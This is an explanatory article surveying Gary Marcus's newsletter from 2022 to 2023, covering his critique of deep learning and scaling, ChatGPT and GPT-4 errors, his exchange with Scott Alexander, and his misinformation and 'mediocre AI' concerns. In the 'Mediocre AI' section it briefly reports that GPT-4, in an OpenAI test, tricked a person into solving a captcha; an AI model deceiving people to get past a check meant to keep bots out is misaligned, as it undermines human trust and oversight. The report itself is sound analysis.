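# Gary Marcus's newsletter, 2022 to 2023: ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter and the Senate

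## Who is Gary Marcus, and what was his newsletter arguing before ChatGPT?

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of deep learning, the method behind most current artificial intelligence. In May 2022 he started a newsletter on the publishing platform Substack. Over its first two years he used it to criticize the chatbot ChatGPT and its successor model GPT-4, to explain why he had signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development, and to press for regulation. He also pressed for regulation before the US Senate in May 2023. Marcus formed the technical view behind these posts in the 1990s, while studying how children learn verbs.

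He did that work at MIT with the psychologist Steven Pinker, he recalled in an interview for the Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021). Some researchers had built neural networks to explain why children say "breaked" without assuming that a child has a rule like "add -ed". Marcus compared the networks with children and found that the networks were roughly right about the errors but wrong about when children generalize. He later moved to New York University, and by 2023 he was an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science there, according to the New York Times Magazine interview *How Do We Ensure an A.I. Future That Allows for Human Thriving?* He also founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber acquired in 2016, according to Penguin Random House's author page, *Gary Marcus*. In 2019 he and Ernest Davis, a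 computer scientist at NYU, published *Rebooting AI: Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*. The newsletter's first name, "The Road to AI We Can Trust", echoes that subtitle.

A few terms recur throughout his writing. A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Engineers train it by running examples through it and adjusting the weights to bring its outputs closer to the right ones. Deep learning means training many-layered networks on large amounts of data. A large language model (LLM) is a network trained to predict the next piece of text; the best-known one in early 2022 was OpenAI's GPT-3. The scaling hypothesis is the view that more data, computing power and parameters are enough to turn such networks into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence.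 Marcus rejects this hypothesis and favors neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules, databases or logical reasoning.

### The 1998 experiment

In *Not on the Best Path*, Marcus described to Leah Hoffmann a small experiment from 1998 that best illustrates why he wants symbols. He took the simple networks popular at the time, with one hidden layer between input and output, and trained them on the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns the number it is given. He wrote the numbers in binary and used only even ones for training. The networks then handled some even numbers that had not been in the training set, but they failed systematically on odd numbers.

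The cause is the last digit. In binary, every even number ends in 0 (2 is 0010, 6 is 0110) and every odd number ends in 1. Training changes a weight in proportion to the activity of the unit that feeds it. The input unit for the last digit was always at 0, so the weights leading out of it never changed. The output unit for the last digit learned to output 0, which had always been correct. Given 7, or 0111, such a network will tend to return 0110, which is 6.

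Marcus concluded that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function." A person who has grasped the rule "give back what you got" can apply it to any number. The network had fitted a curve through its examples, so it could handle new cases close to them (interpolation) but not cases outside their range (extrapolation).

The training examples fit "copy every digit except the last and write 0" as well as they fit the identity function, so nothing in the data could have corrected the network. Marcus's argument allows for this, because he is interested in why people pick the identity function. The next year he published a study in *Science* suggesting that infants already do something similar. After listening for two minutes to made-up sentences with a fixed pattern, such as "la la ta", they could tell when he changed the pattern, even with new words. In *The Algebraic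 Mind* (2001) he used such evidence to argue that the mind manipulates symbols. He told the Carnegie Council that one reviewer had called his earlier paper on the networks a "terrorist attack" on the field.

The 1998 networks had separate weights for each digit position, whereas a current language model applies the same weights at every position. A 1 in the last place is therefore nothing new to a language model, and it can easily copy a binary number. Marcus applies the general pattern to modern systems, arguing that they do well near their training data and break down far from it. That claim needs its own evidence. It is also imprecise, because nobody has a good measure of "far" for a model trained on a large share of everything people have written.

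### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Two months before starting the newsletter, Marcus made the case at length in his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which the science magazine Nautilus published on March 10, 2022.

He opens with a failed forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Six years later, Marcus wrote, it had not replaced a single radiologist. This is a fair criticism of the forecast but a weaker one of the technology, because radiologists can keep their jobs even if a machine reads scans well.

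Marcus also says that deep learning makes errors on unusual cases, which he calls outliers. He thinks it suits tasks where a rough answer will do, such as finding a rabbit among the photos on his phone, but not tasks where one error can kill someone. A Tesla in self-driving mode failed to recognize a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of a road, and the driver had to take over. An image system identified an apple as an iPod because someone had stuck a paper "iPod" label on it. Marcus and Davis found similar errors in GPT-3. They gave it a story about a thirsty person with a cold who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice, and it continued with "drink it. You are now dead." A later OpenAI system wrote that some experts think eating a sock helps the brain come out of an altered state. Fluent false statements like this are usually called hallucinations.

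The essay then turns to scaling, the part that people still argue about. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had reported "scaling laws", by which a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as parameters, data and computing power grow. Marcus objects that the laws measure how well a model predicts words, which "is not tantamount to" the deep comprehension that true AI would need. He adds that they are only observed regularities and could stop holding, as he thinks Moore's law, the long trend in computer chips, arguably did. For evidence he cites a DeepMind paper in which larger models stopped improving much on some measures of toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and a Google paper from which he concludes that size made models more fluent but no more trustworthy.

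The first doubt is the better one. The scaling laws showed diminishing returns from the start. In Kaplan's results, doubling the number of parameters cut the prediction error by only about 5 percent. So the real question was how much each further cut would improve truthfulness or reasoning, which the laws didn't predict either way. A handful of early measurements supported Marcus, but newer models soon outperformed the ones measured.

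Marcus would add symbol manipulation to deep learning. He uses "symbol" to mean a code that stands for something, and manipulating symbols means applying operations to them, as in algebra. Given x = y + 2 and y = 12, anyone can work out that x is 14, and the same procedure works for any value of y, familiar or not. Almost all ordinary software works this way, but the 1998 networks did not. Marcus's main example is the NetHack Challenge of 2021, a contest to build programs that play a dungeon game whose map is different every time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry 3 to 1.

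He does not want to go back to symbols alone, which he admits did poorly at recognizing images and speech. He gives four reasons for a hybrid:

- Much of the world's knowledge already exists in symbolic form, and relearning it from scratch is wasteful.
- Deep learning on its own still struggled with arithmetic.
- Symbols are better suited to multi-step reasoning, to querying databases and to formal checks that a program is correct.
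- Nobody can see well enough inside a deep network to know why it gave a particular answer.

His examples of successful hybrids are AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a classical search through possible moves, and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Calling AlphaFold 2 a hybrid stretches the term, because it has some hand-designed structure but relies mostly on a trained network. If that counts as neurosymbolic, many deep-learning researchers could endorse the neurosymbolic approach without changing their views.

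The essay's title is more definite than its text, in which Marcus writes that deep learning "may" be running into scaling limits and is "perhaps" near a point of diminishing returns. When OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 a month after the essay, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, made fun of the title, and by May mocking the skeptics had become a meme. In March 2024, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus doubted that many people had read past the title and said he would soften it slightly. He wrote that the essay was about the obstacles to general intelligence and why scaling would not be enough to overcome them.

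That is a reasonable summary of the essay, but the view its critics attacked was also in it. Marcus argued that deep learning alone will not reach general intelligence, which no picture of an astronaut could refute. He also said that progress was perhaps already slowing, which new models could test within months. The slogan became associated with this second claim, and the next section covers how that claim fared after GPT-4.

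### The first posts

Marcus started his newsletter in reply to a Twitter thread. On May 14, 2022, Nando de Freitas, a senior researcher at Google's sister company DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He was answering a skeptical column in The Next Web about Gato, a new DeepMind system that could do hundreds of tasks, from controlling a robot arm to writing poetry. Marcus woke to the thread and responded with *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. The Next Web called it the newsletter's inaugural edition, which places the founding in mid-May 2022.

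"Alt Intelligence", a term Marcus credits to Naveen Rao, means using huge amounts of data as a substitute for intelligence. Marcus didn't mind people trying this, but he objected to the certainty that it would work. Success on some problems does not guarantee that the same strategy will solve the rest, and he saw the same kinds of failure that Pinker and the philosopher Jerry Fodor had each described in 1988. He conceded that "Scaling-Uber-Alles", his label for de Freitas's position, was unfair, since de Freitas had also asked for better memory and new kinds of data.

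De Freitas had already said that large networks have no trouble creating and manipulating symbols. If he was right, symbols could matter as much as Marcus thought without engineers having to build them in. Marcus replied that DALL-E 2 could not reliably draw a red cube on top of a blue cube. That was true in May 2022, but it described only one model. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, took a position between theirs. He agreed that the field was missing some fundamental concepts, O'Reilly reported, but did not share Marcus's belief that symbols were the missing piece. Pinker approved of the tests by Marcus, his former student, in *Will future deep learning models …*, and thought the question of whether scaling leads to AGI was ill-conceived because he finds the idea of "general intelligence" meaningless.

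Marcus's most careful early post was about image generators. In April, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, had tried 14 prompts on the system and got at least one fully correct image for only five of them. Google then announced a rival, Imagen, and claimed that it had a deep level of language understanding. In *Horse rides astronaut*, from about the end of May, Marcus pointed out that Imagen could draw an astronaut riding a horse but failed four times out of four when asked for a horse riding an astronaut. Defenders suggested that the training images were to blame, or that the system had too much common sense to draw such a thing. But a Google scientist, Behnam Neyshabur, got the picture by wording the request differently. Marcus argued that Imagen could therefore draw the scene, and that the fault had to lie in the link between words and image.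 He thought the system was doing something like keyword matching and lacked compositionality, the ability to build the meaning of a phrase from its parts and their order.

This neat reasoning shows that Imagen could draw the scene, but it goes too far in allowing only one explanation for the remaining errors. A strong bias toward astronauts riding horses might override a short prompt but not a more explicit one. Marcus openly said that Google had not let him use Imagen and that he was working from examples others had published. The blogger Scott Alexander drew the opposite lesson from errors like these. An index of his archive, *Gary Marcus*, lists his June 2022 reply under a title that sums up his view, *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*.

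The most widely circulated post was about LaMDA, a Google language model. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at the company, had come to believe it was sentient. On June 12 Marcus answered with *Nonsense on Stilts*. He wrote that LaMDA was a form of autocomplete and compared it to a Scrabble player who plays foreign words for points without knowing what they mean. People fall for such programs because of what he and Davis call the gullibility gap, the same habit of mind that makes people see a face in a cinnamon bun. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh agreed that the claim was nonsense but objected to Marcus's confidence, in an exchange recounted in Inframethodology's *Sentience on Stilts*. He said nobody has a satisfactory definition of consciousness, so nobody really knows. The objection has some force against the phrase "not even slightly" in Marcus's subtitle, but less against his main point,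 which is that the transcripts are poor evidence because a system trained on human conversation will talk about its feelings whether or not it has any.

### Name and readers

The newsletter was still called "The Road to AI We Can Trust" when TechCrunch interviewed Marcus in May 2023, the week of his Senate testimony. By September 6, when *Vaporware* (Murrell, 2023) summarized one of his posts, it had its present name, "Marcus on AI", so he must have changed it at some point that summer. The web address of Reletter's directory entry, *Marcus on AI*, still contains the old title.

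Readership figures for *Marcus on AI* come from well after its first two years. Its home page lists over 123,000 subscribers. By about June 2026, Reletter had counted 524 issues and reported that "thousands" of people paid, though every issue was free to read.

Marcus's posts also reached people who didn't subscribe, because other outlets quoted and republished them. Fortune (2022) quoted the LaMDA piece the day after it appeared, and the Institute of Art and Ideas, a British publisher of philosophy, republished it. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, in Scientific American, made much the same argument about Gato and GPT-3. His posts were reprinted most regularly on the blog of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computer scientists, the profession he was criticizing. His author page there lists his posts on GPT-4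 and on AI oversight, along with *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?*, from August 2023.

ChatGPT increased demand for the newsletter, and Marcus posted more often. Rubin's *AI Reading List* records fourteen posts for February 2023, most of them about chatbots. TechCrunch partly credited the newsletter for Marcus's rising profile that spring.

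## What did he say was wrong with ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has it held up?

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and more than a million people signed up in under two weeks. Users soon began sharing its mistakes. In one example, it recommended churros, the fried pastries, for surgery because "their compact size allows for greater precision and control". A reader asked Marcus how the same system could be so clever and so stupid, and he answered in December in *How come GPT can seem so brilliant one minute*.

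Marcus called GPT "the king of pastiche" because it mimics people by recombining things they have written. He didn't think its fluency was luck, like monkeys at typewriters sometimes hitting on a good sentence, though he thought the linguist Emily Bender came close to explaining it that way. Monkeys would need billions of years to type one fluent paragraph about churros, even with a crowd of people picking out the good pages, whereas almost every paragraph GPT writes is fluent.

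In rough terms, the model recombines what people have written, and that writing attaches properties to things, such as a number of Eurovision wins to a country. The model stores each word as an embedding, a list of numbers, and words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. This makes it good at swapping in synonyms and related phrases, but a swap can break the link between a thing and its property, which Marcus calls a binding. Churros and forceps, for example, are both small. Some small things do give a surgeon more precision, and GPT attached that property to churros. The answer sounds plausible because each piece goes back to something a person said, usually about something real, but no step in the process checks whether the new combination is true.

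This account of the churro answer is convincing, but it is a sketch based only on GPT's output. Marcus drew a much bigger conclusion from it, that GPT never fully masters an abstract relationship. He wrote that GPT has no general grasp that a country with more wins than another is the better candidate for having the most. Blunders can show that one model lacks such a rule, at least some of the time, but they are weak evidence about the next model.

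In February 2023, in *Inside the Heart of ChatGPT's Darkness*, Marcus extended the idea to ChatGPT's guardrails, the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. OpenAI had people rate the model's answers and then adjusted the model toward the kind they preferred, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Marcus argued that this teaches ChatGPT to refuse requests worded like the ones it learned to refuse, without reasoning about right and wrong. He expected new lapses to keep appearing as OpenAI patched the published ones, because the patches would be just as superficial. The lapses of early 2023 are good evidence that the guardrails were shallow, but weaker evidence that they relied only on text similarity, since wording sways people's moral judgments too.

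### The exchange with Scott Alexander

Marcus and Alexander had already argued in June 2022 about what failures like these prove. For *My Bet*, Alexander went back to prompts that Marcus had published in January 2020 to show the failings of GPT-2, the model before GPT-3. In one, two trophies are on a table and another is added, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. Alexander tried nine of the failed prompts on a newer version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly one marks. He then tried six that the original GPT-3 had failed, taken from Marcus and Davis's *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), and gave the newer version a score of four and a half. He concluded that whenever Marcus gives an example of a failure, the next model fixes it within a year or two. He stressed that Marcus might still be right about a deeper limit, but that the examples weren't evidence of one.

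The juice story from the Nautilus essay was among the six. In the full prompt, you absentmindedly add the grape juice, then sniff the drink but can't smell anything because you have a cold. The original GPT-3 ended the story with "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis attributed this to word patterns. The accidental ingredient, the sniff and the blocked nose all fit a story about poison, in which the drinker tends to die. The newer version had you take a sip to find out whether grape juice ruins the taste of cranberry juice.

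That is a sensible ending, and Alexander marked it correct, but it doesn't show why the model did better. The model may have learned something about juice, or it may only have become less likely to kill off its characters. Putting antifreeze in the teaspoon would show which, because the ending would change only if the model had learned about juice. Alexander did try a similar example alongside each prompt, to make sure that OpenAI hadn't added Marcus's examples by hand, but he would have learned more by testing both the harmless and the deadly version.

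Marcus replied the next day with *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He agreed that the model had become more likely to get any given example right, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he said the same kinds of failure remained: errors in biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, losing track of objects and people, and non sequiturs. He also passed on a good objection from Davis. Alexander had retested only the prompts that the old model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any on which the new one did worse. Since GPT-3's answers vary from one run to the next, retesting only failures will show some improvement even if nothing has changed. Davis ran the whole set and found a more modest gain, with some answers getting worse.

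Davis had also tried adding "Let's think step by step" to a question, a new trick that had raised GPT-3's scores on some benchmarks. He asked when Sally's cow, which had died the day before, would be alive again. GPT-3's answer was nine months, based on the reasoning that burying the cow takes a few hours and a new cow takes nine months to be born.

Marcus then offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access to GPT-4 and the model was basically the same design with more data. Alexander declined because he expected Marcus to win.

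Both predictions could easily come true. If GPT-4 got 98 percent of such questions right, nearly all the old examples would be fixed, as Alexander expected. But Marcus and Davis had tried about 150 prompts on GPT-3, and GPT-4 would fail about three out of that many. The chance of at least one failure would be about 95 percent (1 − 0.98^150).

They disagreed mainly about how far GPTs could improve. Marcus held that training on more text improves pattern matching but never produces a model of how the world works. Alexander suspected that people build their models of the world from pattern matching, and he saw no reason for GPTs to stop improving before they reached human level. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73 percent, compared with 63 percent for GPT-3. He called himself close to 50-50 on the theory, and he gave a 66 percent chance that, before 2030, a language model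 based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning.

### Seven forecasts and fifteen prompts

On Christmas Day 2022 Marcus published *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*. He had not used the model, but he knew people who had, and he guaranteed that "minds will be blown". He then made seven "dark predictions":

1. GPT-4 would still make stupid errors that nobody could foresee.
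2. Its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world would be unreliable, and so would its medical advice.
3. Hallucinations would be common and easy to induce.
4. Programmers could not reliably connect its output to databases and other software.
5. It would not be AGI. Without outside help it could not drive a car reliably, for example, or beat Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy.
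6. Alignment, meaning getting the system to follow human values reliably, would remain unsolved.
7. Large language models would be only part of an eventual AGI, which would need more structure, more built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Marcus called it both amazing and a failure in *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures*, which Communications of the ACM reprinted. It did astonishingly well on exams like the LSAT, and companies had already built it into products. But he thought it was better than GPT-3 only in quantity, not in kind, and he saw no solution to the problems of truthfulness and reliability he had raised in Nautilus. He also objected that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the model's size, design or training data, so nobody could explain its successes or predict its failures. A few weeks later, in *GPT-5 and irrational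 exuberance*, he wrote that none of his predictions had proved incorrect.

That is mostly fair for GPT-4. But several of the forecasts were hard to get wrong, because Marcus predicted that a flaw would persist without specifying how often it would appear. A model that hallucinated half as often as GPT-3 would still have confirmed them.

One of Alexander's readers ran the opposite test soon after the release, giving GPT-4 all fifteen prompts from *My Bet*. It answered every one correctly, including the one about grape juice. The test was limited because the reader used the published wording and left out the rest of Marcus's prompts. The reader also began by telling GPT-4 to complete each prompt in fifty words or less, which made the task clearer.

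The published wording raises the problem of contamination. If test questions are in the training data, a score is a poor guide to performance on new questions. Marcus had warned against testing GPT on famous examples word for word. The suspicion predates GPT-4. A contributor to Mind Matters (2022) asked GPT-3 whether a banana or an angry cat is easier to catch, and it answered the banana, because bananas are smaller. A day later it answered that an angry cat is more agile, and he concluded that OpenAI's staff had corrected the answer by hand.

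Defenders of the GPT-4 test had two replies. One person reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which is a good check but a small one. Another pointed out that Marcus's articles contain GPT-3's wrong endings, so a model that had memorized them would presumably repeat the mistakes. That argument is weaker because Alexander had published several correct endings in June 2022, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4 had seen them. Still, Alexander had predicted the score of fifteen out of fifteen, and Marcus had also forecast that GPT-4 would solve many of the specific items in earlier tests.

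### From the wall to GPT-5

In April 2022 Sam Altman mocked Marcus by asking for the confidence of a "mediocre deep learning skeptic". When Altman spoke in Cambridge on November 1, 2023 (the date is from the Hermiston Herald), a student asked whether scaling up language models would lead to AGI. "I think we need another breakthrough," he said, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI*. He thought that training a model to imitate human text would not produce a system that could discover new physics, which was his test for superintelligence.

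Marcus called this the "sweetest vindication of all" in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?* He was half right, since Altman now agreed that scaling alone would probably not reach AGI. But Altman also said, as The Decoder reported, that OpenAI would keep pursuing its current approach and that the peak was "still pretty far away". That contradicts the Nautilus essay's other idea, that progress was perhaps already slowing in early 2022. When readers objected, Marcus granted that Altman was not really "full Gary Marcus".

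Marcus himself called GPT-4 clearly better than GPT-3, which already counted against the idea of an early slowdown. His forecast for GPT-5 held up better. In April 2023, when some people expected GPT-5 to be AGI, he called it a "safe bet" that it would be somewhat better than GPT-4 but similar, with the same kinds of flaws. Shortly before GPT-5's release, he reissued his old forecasts as *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, and admitted that he had replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" and trimmed a few lines. The cuts included the warning about medical advice.

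OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it disappointed many people. Marcus wrote in *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* that users had posted its silly errors within hours and that it still broke the rules of chess. He told Fortune (2025) that it was "not a terrible model" but not the leap that people had been led to expect. Others were starting to agree with him. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that companies had turned from building bigger models to further training their existing ones, which brought small gains rather than great leaps. In *OpenAI's Waterloo?* Marcus cited a survey in which the vast majority of academic AI researchers doubted that scaling would reach AGI.

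Marcus cited a new study from Arizona State University, which found that step-by-step reasoning breaks down outside the training data. He wrote that the models' failure to generalize was no accident and explained why every company kept falling short. Fourteen months later, that claim looked much less secure.

### The proofs of 2026

Marcus wrote in *GPT-5 and irrational exuberance* that "GPT's regurgitate ideas; they don't invent them." He added that they had never been good at scientific discovery and that their strength would always be making things up.

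In October 2026 AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had used for decades to argue that many problems are hard. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which you must decide whether a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, with three variables in each condition, can all hold at once. Trying every combination takes 2 to the power n steps. Some methods are faster, but the hypothesis was that every method needs exponentially many steps as n grows. OpenAI announced a faster algorithm on October 26, and Anthropic followed a day later with *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model discovered Anthropic's result, which also has a proof in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument.

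The discovery has no practical use so far. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input is far too big for any computer to hold. But the hypothesis was about inputs that grow without limit, and for those it is false. A model could not have copied this from its training text, because researchers had spent years building on the opposite assumption. Researchers could also follow the proof, and they posted simpler ones within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

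Marcus can point out that he was writing about GPTs "on their own", and the systems of 2026 have had a great deal of training beyond predicting text. His sentence about regurgitation is therefore defensible if read narrowly. But his forecast that language models would be "at most only a tiny part" of whatever technology transforms science has not held up, at least in mathematics, where they come up with the ideas.

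His own response has been cautious. When OpenAI published a large batch of mathematical results on October 6, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that the company had not disclosed its procedure or failure rate. He wrote that the system might be a real step toward AGI or a clever use of Lean with no generality. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the prime numbers. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), Marcus called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that the proof is 250,000 pages long. He compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue's win over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which led to little else. The comparison is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, while people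 use Claude for all kinds of work.

### Is this neurosymbolic AI?

Marcus also sees the Riemann proof as support for his own program. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean, a symbolic system, and on mathlib, its library of more than two million lines of handwritten mathematics. He had predicted in 2024 that methods with a built-in check would help mathematics more than other fields. He makes a similar point about the industry, writing in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that comments from insiders appeared to confirm his forecast that pure scaling would run out. Companies have since relied heavily on training models to reason in steps and on giving them tools, and he had always said that models would need more than size.

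This view has some support. In 2022 he listed formal checking among his reasons for wanting symbols, and Lean does formal checking. Hybrids can also perform better. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a purely symbolic program built for a contest of visual puzzles with tight limits on computing power. Combined with the previous year's best neural entry, the program scored 31.5 percent, higher than either scored alone.

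But Lean only checks the proofs it is given. Marcus's own argument about monkeys typing at random applies here. If they would not produce a good paragraph in billions of years, even with people sorting the pages, then a perfect proof checker would not find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis unless the ideas it was given were already very good. In this case, the ideas came from Alpöge and a neural network. Human mathematicians use Lean too, and nobody concludes from this that their brains lack a symbolic part.

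Training models to reason fits Marcus's research program even less well, because it adjusts the weights of the same kind of network and adds no explicit rules. The software that often grades answers during that training could be called symbolic, but it is not part of the finished model. In December 2022 Marcus had asked for "genuinely new architectures" with explicit knowledge and world models "at their very core". A language model that sends its work to an outside checker is much more modest. If it counts as neurosymbolic, then so does a language model with a calculator, and the term no longer distinguishes Marcus's position from that of the people he was arguing with.

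Models' success with Lean, a proof checker, also counts against Marcus's forecast about connecting models to other software, and against his complaint, in a 2023 post that Communications of the ACM reprinted, that they could not reliably use outside tools. Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step, so models must be very precise to use it. But they can try again after each failure, and most jobs outside mathematics have no such checker.

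### Hallucination and reliability

No one disputes that hallucinations persist. In August 2025 Marcus quoted a psychologist who had found that the chatbot Grok reversed the conclusion of his own best-known paper and gave an effect size of .33 instead of .97. But anecdotes can't show whether hallucinations are "common". Marcus saw this problem early. In another post that Communications of the ACM reprinted, he complained that reports of errors were scattered and unsystematic, and that outsiders had no access to whatever OpenAI was collecting.

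Marcus also wrote, in April 2023, that very little of what GPT-4 did was "fully replicable". He said it sometimes summarized a text well and sometimes didn't. A test that asks each question only once can't show whether the model would get it right again, so a perfect score on a single run of fifteen prompts would not refute this criticism.

His examples of outright errors have become outdated faster. GPT-5 got several of his first questions right and "only fell apart altogether" when he turned to pictures. He had earlier asked the free version of ChatGPT for a table of every US state with its population, area and income, and it left some states out. A critic gave the same request to o1, a paid OpenAI model trained to reason in steps, and it listed all fifty, though the critic acknowledged that some of the figures were probably still wrong. Alexander had described this pattern in 2022, except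 that this time the better model was already on sale when Marcus complained.

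## Why did he sign the pause letter if he thought AGI was far off?

For most of 2022, Marcus treated hallucinations as evidence of how little language models understand. Within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, he was also treating them as a danger to the public. His December 2022 post *AI's Jurassic Park moment* called ChatGPT and similar systems "a real and imminent threat to the fabric of society".

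He signed for three reasons. The systems are unreliable and can generate explanations of why crushed porcelain is good in breast milk. Anyone can automate them to produce misinformation on an unprecedented scale. They also cost almost nothing to run, so the price of disinformation is heading toward zero. Russian troll farms, he wrote, spent more than a million dollars a month during the 2016 US election, whereas a custom-trained language model could now be bought outright for less than $500,000.

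On those figures the model would pay for itself in about two weeks, but only if it replaced everything a troll farm spends money on. Besides writing posts, a troll farm has to run the accounts, keep platforms from deleting them and find readers, and a language model helps less with those jobs.

Marcus made a better point about the propagandists themselves, citing a 2016 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, on Russia's "firehose of propaganda". This method relies on volume and aims to leave people unsure what to believe, so propagandists who use it don't mind if the model contradicts itself. It follows, though Marcus didn't say so, that fixing hallucinations would not remove the danger, because a model that reliably followed instructions could still write lies on request.

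Marcus had two recent cases. In mid-November Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, and withdrew it three days later after reports that it could produce political and scientific misinformation. By then Meta had already published how to build it. Then users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, posted so many wrong answers from ChatGPT that the site temporarily banned ChatGPT answers. Marcus thought the site could fail if programmers stopped trusting its more than 30 million questions and answers. Stack Overflow is the stronger case because the damage had already happened, but most of the people posting there were not trying to deceive anyone. Their posts show how easily produced, unreliable text can spoil a shared resource, which is a different problem from propaganda.

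Marcus proposed four remedies:

- Social media companies and search engines should adopt bans like Stack Overflow's and remove users who regularly post misleading machine-written content.
- Countries should consider treating misinformation like libel, so that people could sue over it if the malice and the volume were great enough.
- Platforms should verify accounts more strictly, using systems that keep out bots but let people stay anonymous.
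- Researchers should build a new kind of AI to detect misinformation, joining language models to databases and reasoning.

A pause was not on the list. Marcus wrote that the models were "here to stay" and that society was "almost certain to be overrun by a tidal wave of misinformation".

### Did the wave arrive?

Marcus soon gave a date for the wave he had forecast, which made the forecast easier to check. In April 2023 he told Marketplace (2023), a public radio program, that he feared digital manipulation would make the 2024 election a "train wreck".

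Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier disagreed in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (October 2023). They argued that a shortage of falsehoods had never limited misinformation. The internet already contained far more than anyone read, most people saw little of it, and the minority who saw a lot went looking for it, so making more would change little. This is a good reply to the premise about cost, but they were forecasting too.

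After the elections, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in a database of political deepfakes that journalists had collected from around the world. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), they reported that half of the 78 were not meant to deceive. Journalists in Venezuela, for instance, had used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar to each deceptive deepfake without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

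That counts heavily against the train wreck. It counts less against the wave, because Marcus was mainly worried about huge amounts of text, and a collection of deepfakes that journalists noticed will miss most of that. Still, if a flood of fake text reached voters in 2024, it had no visible effect of the size he feared.

### Mediocre AI

By March 2023 Marcus was worried about more than misinformation. Geoffrey Hinton had said in a television interview that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, and Marcus publicized the remark with a thought experiment about a 1 percent risk. Marcus was known as a skeptic of language models, so some readers wondered whether he had changed his mind. He replied around March 28 with *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*.

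Marcus still thought language models were an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, a phrase he shared with Yann LeCun, and he didn't expect machines to start rapidly improving themselves any time soon. But he thought people were wrong to equate the risk from AI with the risk from superintelligence. He was worried about "MAI risk", for mediocre AI, which comes from an unreliable system that has huge numbers of users and access to the outside world. He wrote that power often matters more than intelligence, since a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world.

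Companies were providing the access. Adept, a startup, had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any software tool. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 had tricked a person into solving a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. And Europol, the European Union's police agency, had just warned that criminals could use language models to write more convincing phishing messages, imitate particular people's style and help terrorists gather information. Marcus then imagined AI-assisted terrorism leading to nuclear war or a deliberate pandemic. He said nobody knew how likely this was, except that the probability was not zero.

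The central argument is sound. A badly designed autopilot can crash a plane without being intelligent, and nobody needs a theory of AGI to want it fixed. But his examples involve two kinds of danger. Adept's customers might suffer from a model's mistakes, while the criminals in the Europol example would benefit from a model's ability to write like a real person. "Mediocre" describes the first danger well but not the second, which grows as models improve.

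Marcus has been fairly consistent in his views on extinction. He told an interviewer that he was not "that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete enough (Taipei Times, June 2023). He was more worried that companies were building systems they could not control very well.

### From a pause on release to a pause on training

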